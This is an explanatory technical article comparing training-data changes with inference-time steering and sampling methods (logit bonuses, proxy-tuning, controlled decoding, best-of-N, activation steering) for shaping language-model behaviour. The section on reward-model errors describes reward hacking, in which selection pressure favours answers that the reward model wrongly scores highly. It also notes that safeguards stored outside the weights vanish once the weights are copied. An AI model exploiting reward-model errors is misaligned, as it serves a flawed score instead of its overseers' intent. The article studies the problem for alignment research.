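# Changing a language model's training data or changing how it is steered and sampled: effects, guarantees and limits

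## What are the two kinds of intervention, and where does each act?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every fragment that could come next, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, usually billions of adjustable numbers, which a developer sets by training the model on a very large body of text. A developer who dislikes the result can make a training-data intervention, which means changing that text so that training produces different weights. Alternatively, the developer can leave the weights as they are and alter the computation while the model is writing, for instance by forbidding certain words. Both approaches can aim at the same behaviour, though many steps separate the points where they act.

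### From the corpus to the weights

The fragments are called tokens. A typical vocabulary has 50,000 to 100,000 of them, according to Krishnamurthy (2026) in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*. Most are longer than a character and shorter than a word, such as the prefix "re" or the stem "happi", though common words and punctuation marks have their own tokens.

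Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. The Allen Institute for AI pretrained its Olmo 3 family of open models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtrained" them on 100 billion tokens of higher-quality text, then trained them on long documents (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Post-training comes last. It consists of fine-tuning on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers, followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 45 billion tokens for this last stage, less than 1 percent of the total.

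A toy example shows how a single token of training text affects a model. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, and after "The soup was" the model gives "hot" a probability of 0.6, "cold" 0.3 and "awful" 0.1. The next token in the corpus is "awful". The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, here −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. To reduce the loss, the training algorithm computes a gradient, which is, for each token's score, the rate at which the loss would grow if that score went up. *A First-Order Mean Field Control Analysis of Transformer Layers under Cross-Entropy Training* (2026) shows that this gradient equals the predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from that of the true next token, which gives 0.6 for "hot", 0.3 for "cold" and −0.9 for "awful". Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the score of "awful" up and the other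 two down, "hot" twice as strongly as "cold".

The algorithm can change those scores only by changing the weights that produced them. The model uses the same weights for every other passage, so training on a sentence about soup also shifts, very slightly, what it predicts about stew. Deleting the sentence from the corpus removes that update and its side effects. Every training-data intervention works by changing which updates the weights receive.

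### From the weights to the screen

The weights stay fixed when someone uses the finished model. The model looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token of the user's text. In Llama 3, each vector has 4,096 entries, according to Krishnamurthy. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how each layer adds its contribution to a running total, called the residual stream, and passes the sum on. The intermediate vectors are the model's activations. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary.

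The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of 1.79, 1.10 and 0 produce the soup example, since their exponentials are 6, 3 and 1. Logits of 6.79, 6.10 and 5 would give the same probabilities, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (2026) calls this property shifting invariance. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so raising one token's logit lowers the probability of every other token. Together, these probabilities form the token distribution.

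*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) divides the choice of a token into two steps, settling on a distribution and then drawing from it. Greedy decoding puts all the probability on the top candidate, so "hot" is always chosen. Temperature sampling divides the logits by a number before the softmax. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, while 0.5 sharpens the probabilities in the example to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The chosen token is added to the end of the text, and the calculation runs again. Krishnamurthy notes that the user's prompt has no special status in this loop and is just the start of the sequence.

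KL divergence is the usual measure for comparing how far interventions move the token distribution from that of the reference model, the unmodified model they start from. It is the sum of q ln(q/p) over all possible next tokens, where p is a token's probability before the intervention and q is its probability after. If "hot" starts at 0.6 and "cold" at 0.3, an intervention that swapped them would score 0.3 ln(0.3/0.6) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.3), or about 0.21, and one that changed nothing would score 0. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) treats the divergence over a whole answer as a proxy for damage to a model's other abilities.

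### Changing the data

Data filtering removes text before training starts. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a pipeline of rules and machine-learning classifiers that removes documents flagged as containing a stand-in for knowledge about biological threats. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter single tokens instead of whole documents, with medical knowledge as their test case. Developers also filter for more ordinary reasons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists near-duplicate sequences, sexual content and personal data among the material its developers removed, and describes a separate round of safety post-training.

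Upsampling adds documents of a desired kind to the training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) generated millions of documents in which AI systems act well in high-stakes situations, and mixed them into the training text of a 6.9-billion-parameter model at about 1 percent of tokens. The team then gave the model scenarios with two possible actions, one aligned with its developers' intentions and one not. On scenarios that the documents covered, the share of misaligned choices fell from 45 to 9 percent. It also fell from 40 to 6 percent on questions for which the team had written no documents, which suggests that the model had not merely learned the answers.

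A developer can also keep harmful text in the training data and label it. The method in *Safety Pretraining* (2025) inserts a special warning tag at random positions in every passage that a scorer rates as unsafe, and never in safe text, so the model learns to predict the tag wherever harmful material is under way. During generation, a search procedure drops any draft in which the tag becomes a likely next token. This method combines both kinds of intervention, since the model learns the tag in training and the search uses it during generation. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* that the search gives the safest output when the safety data are in the corpus from the beginning. The 3-billion-parameter model in *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) receives 844 kinds of semantic label, rather than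 a single warning, through a separate channel that ordinary text cannot overwrite.

### Changing the generation

Activation steering acts in the middle of the network. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) describes it as injecting a direction into the model's hidden states. To find the direction, researchers typically run the model under two contrasting conditions and subtract one set of activations from the other. In *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026), the system rescales this difference to unit length, multiplies it by a chosen strength and adds it to a layer's attention output during generation. The procedure changes no weights and needs no extra pass through the network. In the soup example, steering would affect the three final scores only indirectly, by altering the activations from which later layers compute them.

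Logit patching directly changes the scores, or logits, that a model gives to possible next tokens. An, Park and colleagues (2026) used it in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* to steer text toward a given reading level. They counted which tokens are unusually frequent in texts at that level and stored the results in a table. At each step, their program adds a fixed bonus to the logits of the model's leading candidates that rank highest in the table. Masking is the extreme case, in which a program sets a forbidden token's probability to zero.

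"Logit patching" is not a settled term. An and colleagues write "logit-level steering", NVIDIA's software documentation uses "logits processing" (*Logits Processing*), and "logit bias" and "logit arithmetic" are also in use. Logit patching is a way of controlling a model's output, but its name is easily confused with activation patching, a research technique for locating where in a network a computation happens. *PatchLens* (2026) explains activation patching with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The researcher runs both, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two cases. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*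 (2025) describes how researchers have repeated such swaps across all layers and positions to map where GPT models recall a fact.

Controlled decoding uses an estimate of how the whole answer will turn out, which steering vectors and tables of bonuses don't contain. Mudgal and colleagues train a separate scorer to predict, from an unfinished answer, the reward that the finished answer will earn. The reward is a number from another model trained, for example, on human preferences. The scorer can adjust the probability of each token as it is generated, or choose among several candidate blocks of text. Best-of-N needs no such prediction because it draws N complete answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. If a developer then fine-tunes the model on the selected answers, a method that Krishnamurthy calls rejection sampling fine-tuning, this selection becomes a training-data intervention.

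### Who can apply each, and who pays

| Intervention | Acts on | Who can apply it | When the cost falls | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, upsampling or labels in pretraining | text behind the weight updates | whoever trains the model | once, before release | retrain, or train further |
| Post-training | the same, on far less text | the developer, or anyone with the weights | once | go back to the earlier weights |
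| Activation steering | activations between layers | the host, or anyone with the weights | every token, usually little | stop adding the vector |
| Logit patching | logits, before the softmax | the same, plus customers if the host allows it | every token, usually little | remove the rule |
| Controlled decoding | choice of token or block | the host, or anyone with the weights | every token or block | disconnect the scorer |
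| Best-of-N | choice among finished answers | anyone who can request several answers | N answers for every one shown | set N to 1 |

The host is whoever runs the model on a server for others to use, and need not be the developer. Hosts can limit how customers control sampling. For example, according to NVIDIA, the widely used serving program SGLang applies a customer's own logit rules only if the host has switched on a particular option.

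The two kinds of intervention differ in how much they cost and when. Ettinger and colleagues trained and evaluated their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model in about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips, at an estimated cost of $2.75 million. Pretraining and its attached stages took 47 of those days. The smaller models of Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 chip-hours each, or about $40,000 at the same rate of $2 an hour. Testing one change to the corpus from scratch requires a training run like these, but once training ends, the change adds nothing to the cost of an answer. Generation-time methods avoid retraining the model but add computation to each answer. Tokenwise controlled decoding calls the scorer for every token, and best-of-N has to finish all its answers before the user sees one. By choosing block by block instead, Mudgal and colleagues reached the same reward with up to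 ten times fewer samples.

Mistakes in the data are also hard to correct. Castillo and colleagues note that a developer who picks a small set of labels and later wants to steer for an attribute those labels don't cover has to restart the whole pipeline. Tice and colleagues offer a partial solution, since adding their documents only in midtraining, the last tenth of base-model training, gave most of the benefit. By contrast, a host can remove a steering vector or a logit rule before the next request. But anyone who copies the weights can also run the model without any safeguard stored outside them.

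A user may be unable to tell from a model's outputs which kind of intervention was used. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, proves that for any given text, changing the logits can turn the model's token distribution into any other distribution over tokens to which the model already gives nonzero probability. A retrained model and an unchanged model whose logits are adjusted during decoding can therefore give identical outputs. The proof assumes the target distribution is known, but finding it for every text is hard.

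### Prompts, classifiers and the terms of comparison

Prompts and separate classifiers belong to neither kind of intervention. An instruction such as "be polite" changes only the input, which the model processes with the same weights and decoder. Classifiers screen requests before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user, and block or pass them without changing the token distribution. Both methods are common and easy to add, so they are useful baselines, but a comparison with prompting depends on how well the prompted model follows instructions. An and colleagues report that their logit bonuses hit the intended reading level 84.5 percent of the time, against 37.1 percent for prompting, which is close to chance with three levels. However, they used a version of Llama 3.1 that had not been tuned to follow instructions.

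Three questions matter when choosing between changing a model's training data and changing how it is steered and sampled. The first is how each changes the token distribution, both where the developer intended and elsewhere. The second is what each can guarantee rather than only make likely. The third is how well each performs on particular safety properties: valid output, lack of dangerous knowledge, not repeating training text, low toxicity, a stable character, and refusal of harmful requests.

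## How do logit patching and controlled decoding change the next token?

Logit patching and token-by-token controlled decoding both add numbers to a model's logits before the softmax. They differ in the source of these numbers, which may be a word count, a pair of smaller models, or a prediction of how the answer will turn out.

### What a bonus does to the odds

Adding d to one logit multiplies that token's exponential, its weight in the softmax, by e^d and leaves the other tokens' weights alone. After renormalising, a token that had probability p has

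p′ = p·e^d / (1 − p + p·e^d)

Equivalently, the rule multiplies the odds, p / (1 − p), by e^d.

In the soup example, "hot" had a probability of 0.6, "cold" 0.3 and "awful" 0.1. Suppose a host adds 1.5 to the logit of "awful". Since e^1.5 is about 4.48, the three weights become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.448. Dividing by their sum, 1.348, gives new probabilities of 0.445, 0.223 and 0.332. The odds on "awful" have risen from 1:9 to roughly 1:2, while "hot" is still exactly twice as likely as "cold". The KL divergence from the original distribution is about 0.20 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

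The effect of a bonus depends on the token's starting probability. The same bonus of 1.5 raises a token from 0.5 to 0.82, but raises one at 0.001 only to 0.0045. Raising a token from one in a million to 0.5 takes a bonus of 13.8. A bonus of −1.5 lowers "awful" from 0.1 to 0.024, and masking is the limit as the bonus goes to minus infinity.

When a host gives the same bonus to a group of tokens, the formula holds with the group's total probability in place of p. A bonus of 1.5 therefore moves a single token distribution by at most 0.27 nats, which happens when the group starts with about 27 percent of the probability. But divergence accumulates over the text, so applying the bonus at every step of a 500-token answer can add up to 136 nats.

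A fixed bonus is also the same in every context. It multiplies the odds of "awful" by 4.48 both after "The soup was" and after "The soup was not", where the word would make the sentence favorable.

### Bonuses from smaller models

An early way round this problem was to compute the bonuses afresh at every step with two small models. *DExperts* (2021) pairs the main model with an "expert", which models text with a wanted attribute, and an "anti-expert", which models text with an unwanted one, such as toxicity. All three models read the same text, and the next token comes from

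softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

where z holds the main model's logits, z⁺ the expert's and z⁻ the anti-expert's, and α sets the strength. In terms of probabilities, the formula multiplies each token's probability by the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's, raised to the power α, and renormalises. Suppose the expert gives "hot", "cold" and "awful" probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, and the anti-expert gives 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. With α at 1, the weight of "awful" falls to a quarter, and the main model's distribution becomes 0.66, 0.32 and 0.02. Where the two small models agree, the main model's preferences stand.

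Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, used the formula to transfer the effects of post-training from a small model to a large one. Their expert was the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, and their anti-expert was the same model before post-training. The difference between the two models' logits is roughly what post-training taught the small model, and they added it to the logits of the untuned 70-billion-parameter version. On a test of hateful prompts, the share of toxic continuations fell from 67 percent to zero. The win rate on open-ended instructions rose from 3.7 to 88.0 percent, compared with 90.4 percent for the large model's own chat version.

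This "proxy-tuning" closed an average of 88 percent of the gap between the untuned and the directly tuned model across five measures, but the results varied widely. On arithmetic word problems, it closed only about half the gap, reaching 32.0 percent correct where direct tuning reached 51.8. On one test of truthfulness, it beat direct tuning, which counts as closing more than 100 percent of the gap. The large model did not always contribute much. On two coding benchmarks, the 70-billion-parameter model steered by a 7-billion-parameter code expert scored 70.7 and 50.6 percent, while the expert alone scored 68.9 and 53.6.

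The offsets can be large enough to make likely tokens that the main model would almost never choose. When Liu and colleagues used an expert trained to put its final answer after four hash symbols, more than 99.7 percent of the steered model's answers used this format. The method runs three models for every token, and all three must share a vocabulary.

### Bonuses from a word count

SWAI, a method from An and colleagues, doesn't need the extra models because it bases its bonuses on token counts. It gives every token a score for each label, such as an elementary, intermediate or advanced reading level. The score is the difference between the token's log odds of appearing in texts with that label and its log odds in all the other texts, divided by the standard error of that difference.

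Suppose a word occurs 200 times in 100,000 tokens of elementary text and 50 times in 100,000 tokens of the rest. The log-odds differ by 1.39, the standard error is 0.16, and the score is about 8.8. With counts of 4 and 1 the ratio would be the same, but the score would be only 1.2, so a rare word is unlikely to top the table by luck. (SWAI also smooths the counts, which changes these figures little.)

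During generation, the 50 highest-scoring of the model's 100 most likely tokens get a bonus of 1.5. Limiting the bonus to tokens in the top 100 keeps out words that suit the label but not the sentence. The table below gives the results in percent, except for perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns the text a lower probability. The reading-level and politeness figures come from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

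| Method | Reading level: accuracy | Reading level: perplexity | Politeness: accuracy | Politeness: perplexity | Toxicity: precision | Toxicity: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.1 | 12.0 | 56.7 | 18.6 | 100 | 0.5 |
| *DExperts* | 35.1 | 13.1 | 68.8 | 15.6 | 72.2 | 58.3 |
| SWAI | 84.5 | 8.9 | 77.2 | 25.9 | 97.6 | 38.5 |

The reading-level result is strong but slightly overstated, because An and colleagues chose a bonus of 1.5 after it gave the best result in their comparison. A bonus of 1.0 gave 65 percent accuracy, and at 2.0 and 2.5 accuracy fell again because the bonus began to override the context. Their check on the score table is more convincing. When they steered towards elementary text with another level's table, accuracy on elementary texts fell from 91.7 to 9.5 percent, so the method's accuracy depended on the word scores.

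For politeness, accuracy rose by 20 points over prompting, but perplexity also rose from 18.6 to 25.9, which suggests less natural text. The method may not inherently make text less natural, because perplexity fell from 38.8 to 31.9 in a 1-billion-parameter model.

Part of the toxicity test asks for toxic text, and recall is the share of those cases in which the model produced it. Recall was close to zero with prompting and 38.5 percent with SWAI. Low recall does not mean that the steered model is dangerous, but it does show that SWAI's bonuses have only a weak effect on toxicity. The score table suggests why. The highest-scoring token for toxic text is "you", ahead of every swear word, and "her", "black" and "women" are all in the top 50. The leading tokens for non-toxic text include "the", "in" and "government", so steering away from toxicity with this table largely means steering towards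 the vocabulary of news reports. Toxicity often depends on how ordinary words combine, which scores for single words cannot capture.

### Forecasting the finished answer

A decoder can also favour tokens that are likely to lead to text with a desired attribute, such as a formal tone. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) trained a classifier to predict from unfinished text whether the finished text will have the attribute. The decoder uses this prediction to adjust each token's probability by Bayes' rule. The probability of a token, given that the finished text will be formal, is proportional to the token's ordinary probability times the probability that text continuing from it will be formal. The method improved results on completing couplets, keeping to a topic and making translations more formal, and a user could combine several attributes by combining their classifiers.

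Mudgal and colleagues extended the idea from yes-or-no attributes to any numerical reward. They define the value V of an unfinished answer as the average reward it would earn if the reference model wrote the rest. The decoder then chooses the next token with probability

π(token) ∝ p(token) · exp(λ · V(text so far + token))

where p is the reference model's probability and λ sets the strength. Taking logarithms shows that λV is simply a logit bonus, recomputed for every candidate at every step. Suppose the value is 0.8 after "hot", 0.5 after "cold" and 0.1 after "awful", and λ is 2. The multipliers are then 4.95, 2.72 and 1.22, and the probabilities move from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.76, 0.21 and 0.03. Only differences in value matter, so if every continuation is equally good the distribution stays as it was.

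Mudgal and colleagues prove that, at a single step, this rule maximizes λ times the expected gain in value, minus the KL divergence from the reference model. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has an optimum of the same exponential form, but over whole answers. The stepwise rule is more limited, partly because V is calculated as if the unmodified reference model will write the rest of the answer, when the steered decoder will.

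V can't be computed exactly because that would require averaging over every possible ending. Mudgal and colleagues compare two ways of training a scorer to estimate it. In the method adapted from Yang and Klein, the reference model writes complete answers, and the scorer is trained to predict each answer's final reward from every one of its openings. One answer's reward is a noisy label for an opening that could have ended in many ways, but the noise averages out with enough answers.

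CD-Q, the paper's own method, instead trains the scorer on its own predictions one token later. For "The soup was", the target is the average of the three values above, weighted by the reference model's probabilities, which is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64. The true reward is used only at the end of an answer, and training passes it back towards earlier tokens. CD-Q can learn from answers that other people or models wrote, as long as the reference model is available to supply the weights. In a test where the reward was the length of the answer, CD-Q's predictions were much less noisy than the other scorer's.

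Adjusting every token worked well for length but did little for helpfulness and harmlessness. Choosing between blocks of text helped more. In blockwise decoding, the model writes K continuations of, for example, 32 tokens each. The decoder keeps the one the scorer rates highest, then repeats the process from there. On the length test, blockwise CD-Q with K at 6 matched choosing among 50 complete answers. On helpfulness and harmlessness, it clearly beat token-by-token control but fell short of choosing among complete answers, and shorter blocks did worse. Part of the reason may be that unfinished text is hard to learn from. Even on complete answers, the CD-Q scorer picked the one people preferred in only 63 percent of held-out pairs, against 71 percent for the reward model used to train it.

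A separate scorer is easy to reuse with other models and to combine with other objectives. Mudgal and colleagues attached one to larger models not used in its training, and it still performed about as well as selecting among complete answers. When decoding for helpfulness and harmlessness made answers longer, they added a length penalty. This returned answers to their original length without retraining any model, though quality fell somewhat.

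### Choosing among complete answers

Best-of-N leaves every token distribution as it is and changes the distribution over whole answers instead.

Ranking all the answers the model might give by their reward, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, makes it possible to calculate the change. The rank u of a random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of N independent ranks has density N·u^(N−1), which piles up near 1 as N grows. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density, which comes to

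log N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 4 this is 0.64 nats, for N = 16 about 1.84, and for N = 1,000 about 5.91. Each doubling of N adds a little less than 0.69. These figures are totals for the whole answer, whereas a logit bonus of 1.5 can add 0.27 nats at every token.

The formula assumes that no two answers tie, but real models can give the same answer more than once. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is in general an upper bound on the divergence. For example, a model that always gives the same answer has a divergence of zero whatever N is. Blockwise decoding has a bound of the same kind for each block. When K is 6, this bound is 0.96 nats, so a 128-token answer made of four 32-token blocks can diverge by at most 3.8 nats.

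Best-of-N is simple, but in the length test of Mudgal and colleagues it gained more reward for a given divergence than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm did. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove that it approaches the best possible trade-off between reward and divergence as answers grow longer, in a simplified setting where the model chooses each token independently and the reward is a sum over tokens. Its weakness is that the number of answers needed grows exponentially with the divergence.

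### When the reward model is wrong

All of this assumes that a higher reward means a better answer. A reward model is only trained to approximate what people want, and its mistakes matter more as N grows. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a serious flaw but gets the top score from the reward model. A single draw returns a flawed answer 0.1 percent of the time, compared with 1.6 percent for best-of-16, 63 percent for best-of-1,000 and nearly 100 percent for best-of-8,192. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimisation. The KL divergence is a poor indicator of the problem, since it is still below 6 nats at N = 1,000.

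Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, made the problem precise. They measure regret, the true reward of some better model that serves as a yardstick minus the true reward of best-of-N. Leaving out constant factors, they prove that regret is at most

R · C · log(R/ε) / N + √(N · ε²)

R is the largest possible reward, and ε is the reward model's typical error on the reference model's ordinary answers. The coverage C is large when the yardstick model favours answers that the reference model rarely gives. As N grows, the first term shrinks because the draws are more likely to include a good answer, but the second term grows because they also include more of the rare answers that the reward model scores wrongly. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which regret grows with the square root of N, so a better proof could not remove this growth in general.

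The best N lies somewhere in between, but even then best-of-N can have regret of order ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible method achieves order ε. If ε is 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring coverage and constants. Huang and colleagues give a method that achieves the lower regret. It accepts answers at random, with a probability that rises in proportion to how far their reward exceeds a cutoff, instead of always taking the answer with the highest reward. Once N is large enough, the method's guarantee no longer depends on N, so drawing more answers doesn't weaken it.

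The experimental results were milder than the worst case. The experiments used up to 8,192 answers per question from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. On grade-school mathematics, best-of-N with a reward model of 1.4 billion parameters lowered accuracy by 5.6 percent compared with no selection, while the new method raised it by 0.9 percent. With a reward model of 7 billion parameters, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1 percent and the new method by 12.4 percent. The damage was greatest with the weakest reward model, and many of the differences between the two methods were within the margin of error.

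Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that the case against best-of-N depends on how performance is measured. Developers often train reward models on pairs of answers, so the rewards may mean little beyond how they rank the answers. Sriraman and Block therefore measure the win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer beats an ordinary one from the reference model. They measure the reward model's error as the share of pairs it ranks in the wrong order, with ties given half weight. Under these measures, they prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

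The two results are compatible. Huang and colleagues' hard cases involve a small set of answers whose true reward differs greatly from the estimate. Such answers can change the average reward a great deal, but each counts as only one loss in a win rate. The win rate is probably the better measure for a chatbot's style. If a rare answer could do serious harm, the average is more informative because it reflects how severe the harm is.

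According to both papers, best-of-N goes wrong when N is too large. Sriraman and Block's remedy, which needs no cutoff calculation, is to draw N answers and return one at random from the top 1/M. In the example of the flawed answer, setting M to 16 keeps the chance of returning it at about 1.6 percent, however large N becomes. As N grows, the divergence approaches log M, or 2.77 nats, compared with 1.84 for best-of-16. A developer still has to choose M, and the ideal value depends on the reward model's error, which developers seldom know.

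### Intervening at only a few tokens

At most points in a text, the next token is easy to predict, as it is after "The capital of France is". Adding a bonus to a token's score there either has no effect or makes the output worse. Liu and colleagues had already found that proxy-tuning mostly promoted tokens related to reasoning and style. If only some tokens matter, a decoder could adjust those and leave the rest unchanged.

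In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a form of controlled decoding that steers only some tokens. Before each token, their program computes the entropy of the token distribution, −Σ p ln p, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. The soup distribution has an entropy of 0.90 nats, while probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of only 0.11. If the entropy is above a threshold, a scorer estimates the value of the ten most likely tokens, and the program multiplies their probabilities by the exponential of those values. Otherwise the program leaves the distribution unchanged. They also tried using the scorer at random tokens, only at the first tokens of an answer, and at tokens chosen from the model's attention patterns. Entropy worked best overall, though steering only the first tokens was competitive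 on safety tests when few tokens were steered.

Steering between 20 and 80 percent of tokens gave the best results for nearly all the models tested. Steering more than that brought no further gain and sometimes made answers worse. About 20 percent was usually enough to match best-of-8 with roughly a quarter of the computation. A threshold near 1.0 for choosing which tokens to steer suited most models and tasks, but it selected more tokens on harmful requests than on ordinary ones because the models were less certain how to respond to them.

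The gains depended on the reference model. When 20 to 40 percent of tokens were steered, untuned Qwen3 models matched their post-trained versions on most benchmarks. Untuned Llama 3 models matched theirs on safety but not on helpfulness or honesty. A scorer can only choose among the candidates the model generates, and Hu and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the untuned models' lack of fluency.

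These scores warrant some caution because they come from a reward model. It is a different model from the one used to train the scorer, but both belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and may make similar errors. Using GPT-4o as the judge in representative settings gave the same relative trends, which makes reward hacking a less likely explanation for the gains.

When a model confidently starts a harmful answer, its entropy is low, so the entropy switch leaves the scorer off when it is needed. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens may have large effects on what follows. Lowering the threshold would catch more of them, but would also bring back the extra computation and loss of quality that sparse steering avoids.

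## What does activation steering change besides its target?

A developer can calculate the effect of a logit bonus in advance, but cannot do so for a steering vector, because the vector acts several layers before the logits. Activation steering can produce effects that no fixed set of logit bonuses could, such as a more cautious manner, but it can also change behaviour that the developer meant to leave alone.

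### From contrasting examples to logits

The simplest steering vector is the difference between a layer's average activations on two sets of text, such as texts that complain and texts that don't. If activations had only two entries and the averages were (2, 3) and (−1, −1), the difference would be (3, 4). Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark of steering methods, rescale the difference to length 1, which here gives (0.6, 0.8), and add it to the activations during generation:

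h′ = h + α·w

where h is the activation at a token, w the steering vector and α the strength. They build each vector from 144 examples, half of which contain the concept.

Averaging cancels what the two sets of text have in common, but any difference besides the intended one stays in the vector. If the complaining texts are also more informal, the vector will push the model's output towards informality too.

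The effect of steering on the logits depends on where the vector is added. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the model computes a token's logit by multiplying the final activation entry by entry with a fixed vector for that token and summing the results. If the vector for "awful" is (1, 1) and the entries of w sum to 1.4, adding α·w after the last layer raises the logit of "awful" by 1.4α in every context. Steering there would only add a fixed amount to each token's logit.

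Researchers usually steer in the middle layers instead, where the effect on later layers depends on the inputs those layers already receive. For example, a unit might pass on only the amount by which its input exceeds 1. If steering raises that input by 2, the output stays at zero when the input was −3, rises by 1 when it was 0, and rises by 2 when it was 4. The inputs depend on the text so far, so the same vector can change a token's logit by different amounts in different contexts. A complaint vector could raise the logit of "awful" after "The soup was" and of "hot" after "The soup was not", which a fixed table of bonuses can't do. But the developer has to run the model to find out what the vector does.

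Other methods find w differently. A linear probe is a small classifier that learns to tell the two sets of activations apart, and its weights can serve as the vector. A sparse autoencoder, which needs no contrasting examples, is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. Researchers then label these directions, or features, with the concepts they seem to represent. ReFT-r1, from Wu and colleagues, trains one vector both to detect a concept and to make text containing it more likely.

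### Steering only some heads, tokens or requests

Inference-time intervention, a method from 2023, limits steering to selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Researchers train a probe on each head's output, pick the heads whose probes best predict a property such as truthfulness, and add vectors only at those heads. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) traces the approach of probing before intervening to this method.

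Most steering methods apply the same strength at every token they steer. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that a prompt's effect varies from token to token. They ran the same answers through Llama 3.2 3B with and without an instruction to flatter the user, and subtracted the activations. The instruction had a strong effect at some tokens and almost none at others. Their method therefore calculates a separate strength for each token from its activation, using a small function trained to imitate a prompt's effect.

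Conditional steering turns steering on or off for a whole request. The program compares the request's activations with a second vector, which represents the condition, and steers only if the match exceeds a threshold. A developer could, for instance, steer only on medical questions.

### Linear gains and quadratic losses

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, derived how the benefit and harm of steering grow with the size of the vector. They label each answer as aligned or misaligned, for example by whether it refuses a harmful request. The behaviour score B is the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, so it runs from −1 to 1. Helpfulness is the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question.

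Their first theorem gives a lower limit on the behaviour score at steering strength r:

B ≥ tanh(a·r + arctanh(B₀))

B₀ is the score without steering and a is a positive constant. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is close to a straight line in the middle of its range and levels off near 1. In terms of odds, the formula means that steering multiplies the odds of an aligned answer by at least e^(2ar), which is like adding at least 2ar to the logits of aligned answers.

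Two assumptions do most of the work. One is that the change in the final activation grows in proportion to r, which holds only for fairly small vectors. The other is much stronger. For the request in question, steering must raise the logit of every aligned answer by more than that of any misaligned answer, with some margin to spare. The constant a is proportional to that margin. (The main text and the proof differ by a factor of two in this constant, which doesn't affect the shape of the curve.)

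The second theorem gives an upper limit on helpfulness:

P ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) · k · (1 + c²r²/2))

P₀ is the probability of a correct answer without steering, c sets how fast performance decays, and k, which lies between 0 and 1, allows for slack in the proof. The assumption here is that steering shifts the logits of the likely answers at random, because the question is unrelated to the steered behaviour. The bound holds with probability 1 − 2/T, where T is the number of likely answers, which is 80 percent for ten answers.

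When steering shifts the logits of wrong answers at random, their combined weight grows roughly with the square of the shift's size, because small increases and decreases nearly cancel. Suppose steering raises one wrong answer's logit by x and lowers another's by x. If the two started out equally likely, their combined weight grows by a factor of (e^x + e^−x)/2, or roughly 1 + x²/2 for small x. That is an increase of half a percent when x is 0.1 and 54 percent when x is 1.

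To see why this favours small strengths, suppose a model gives aligned answers 25 percent of the time and answers 80 percent of unrelated questions correctly. Let a = c = 0.5 and k = 1, and treat both limits as exact.

| Strength r | Aligned answers (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 80 |
| 1 | 48 | 78 |
| 2 | 71 | 73 |
| 4 | 95 | 57 |
| 8 | 99.9 | 31 |

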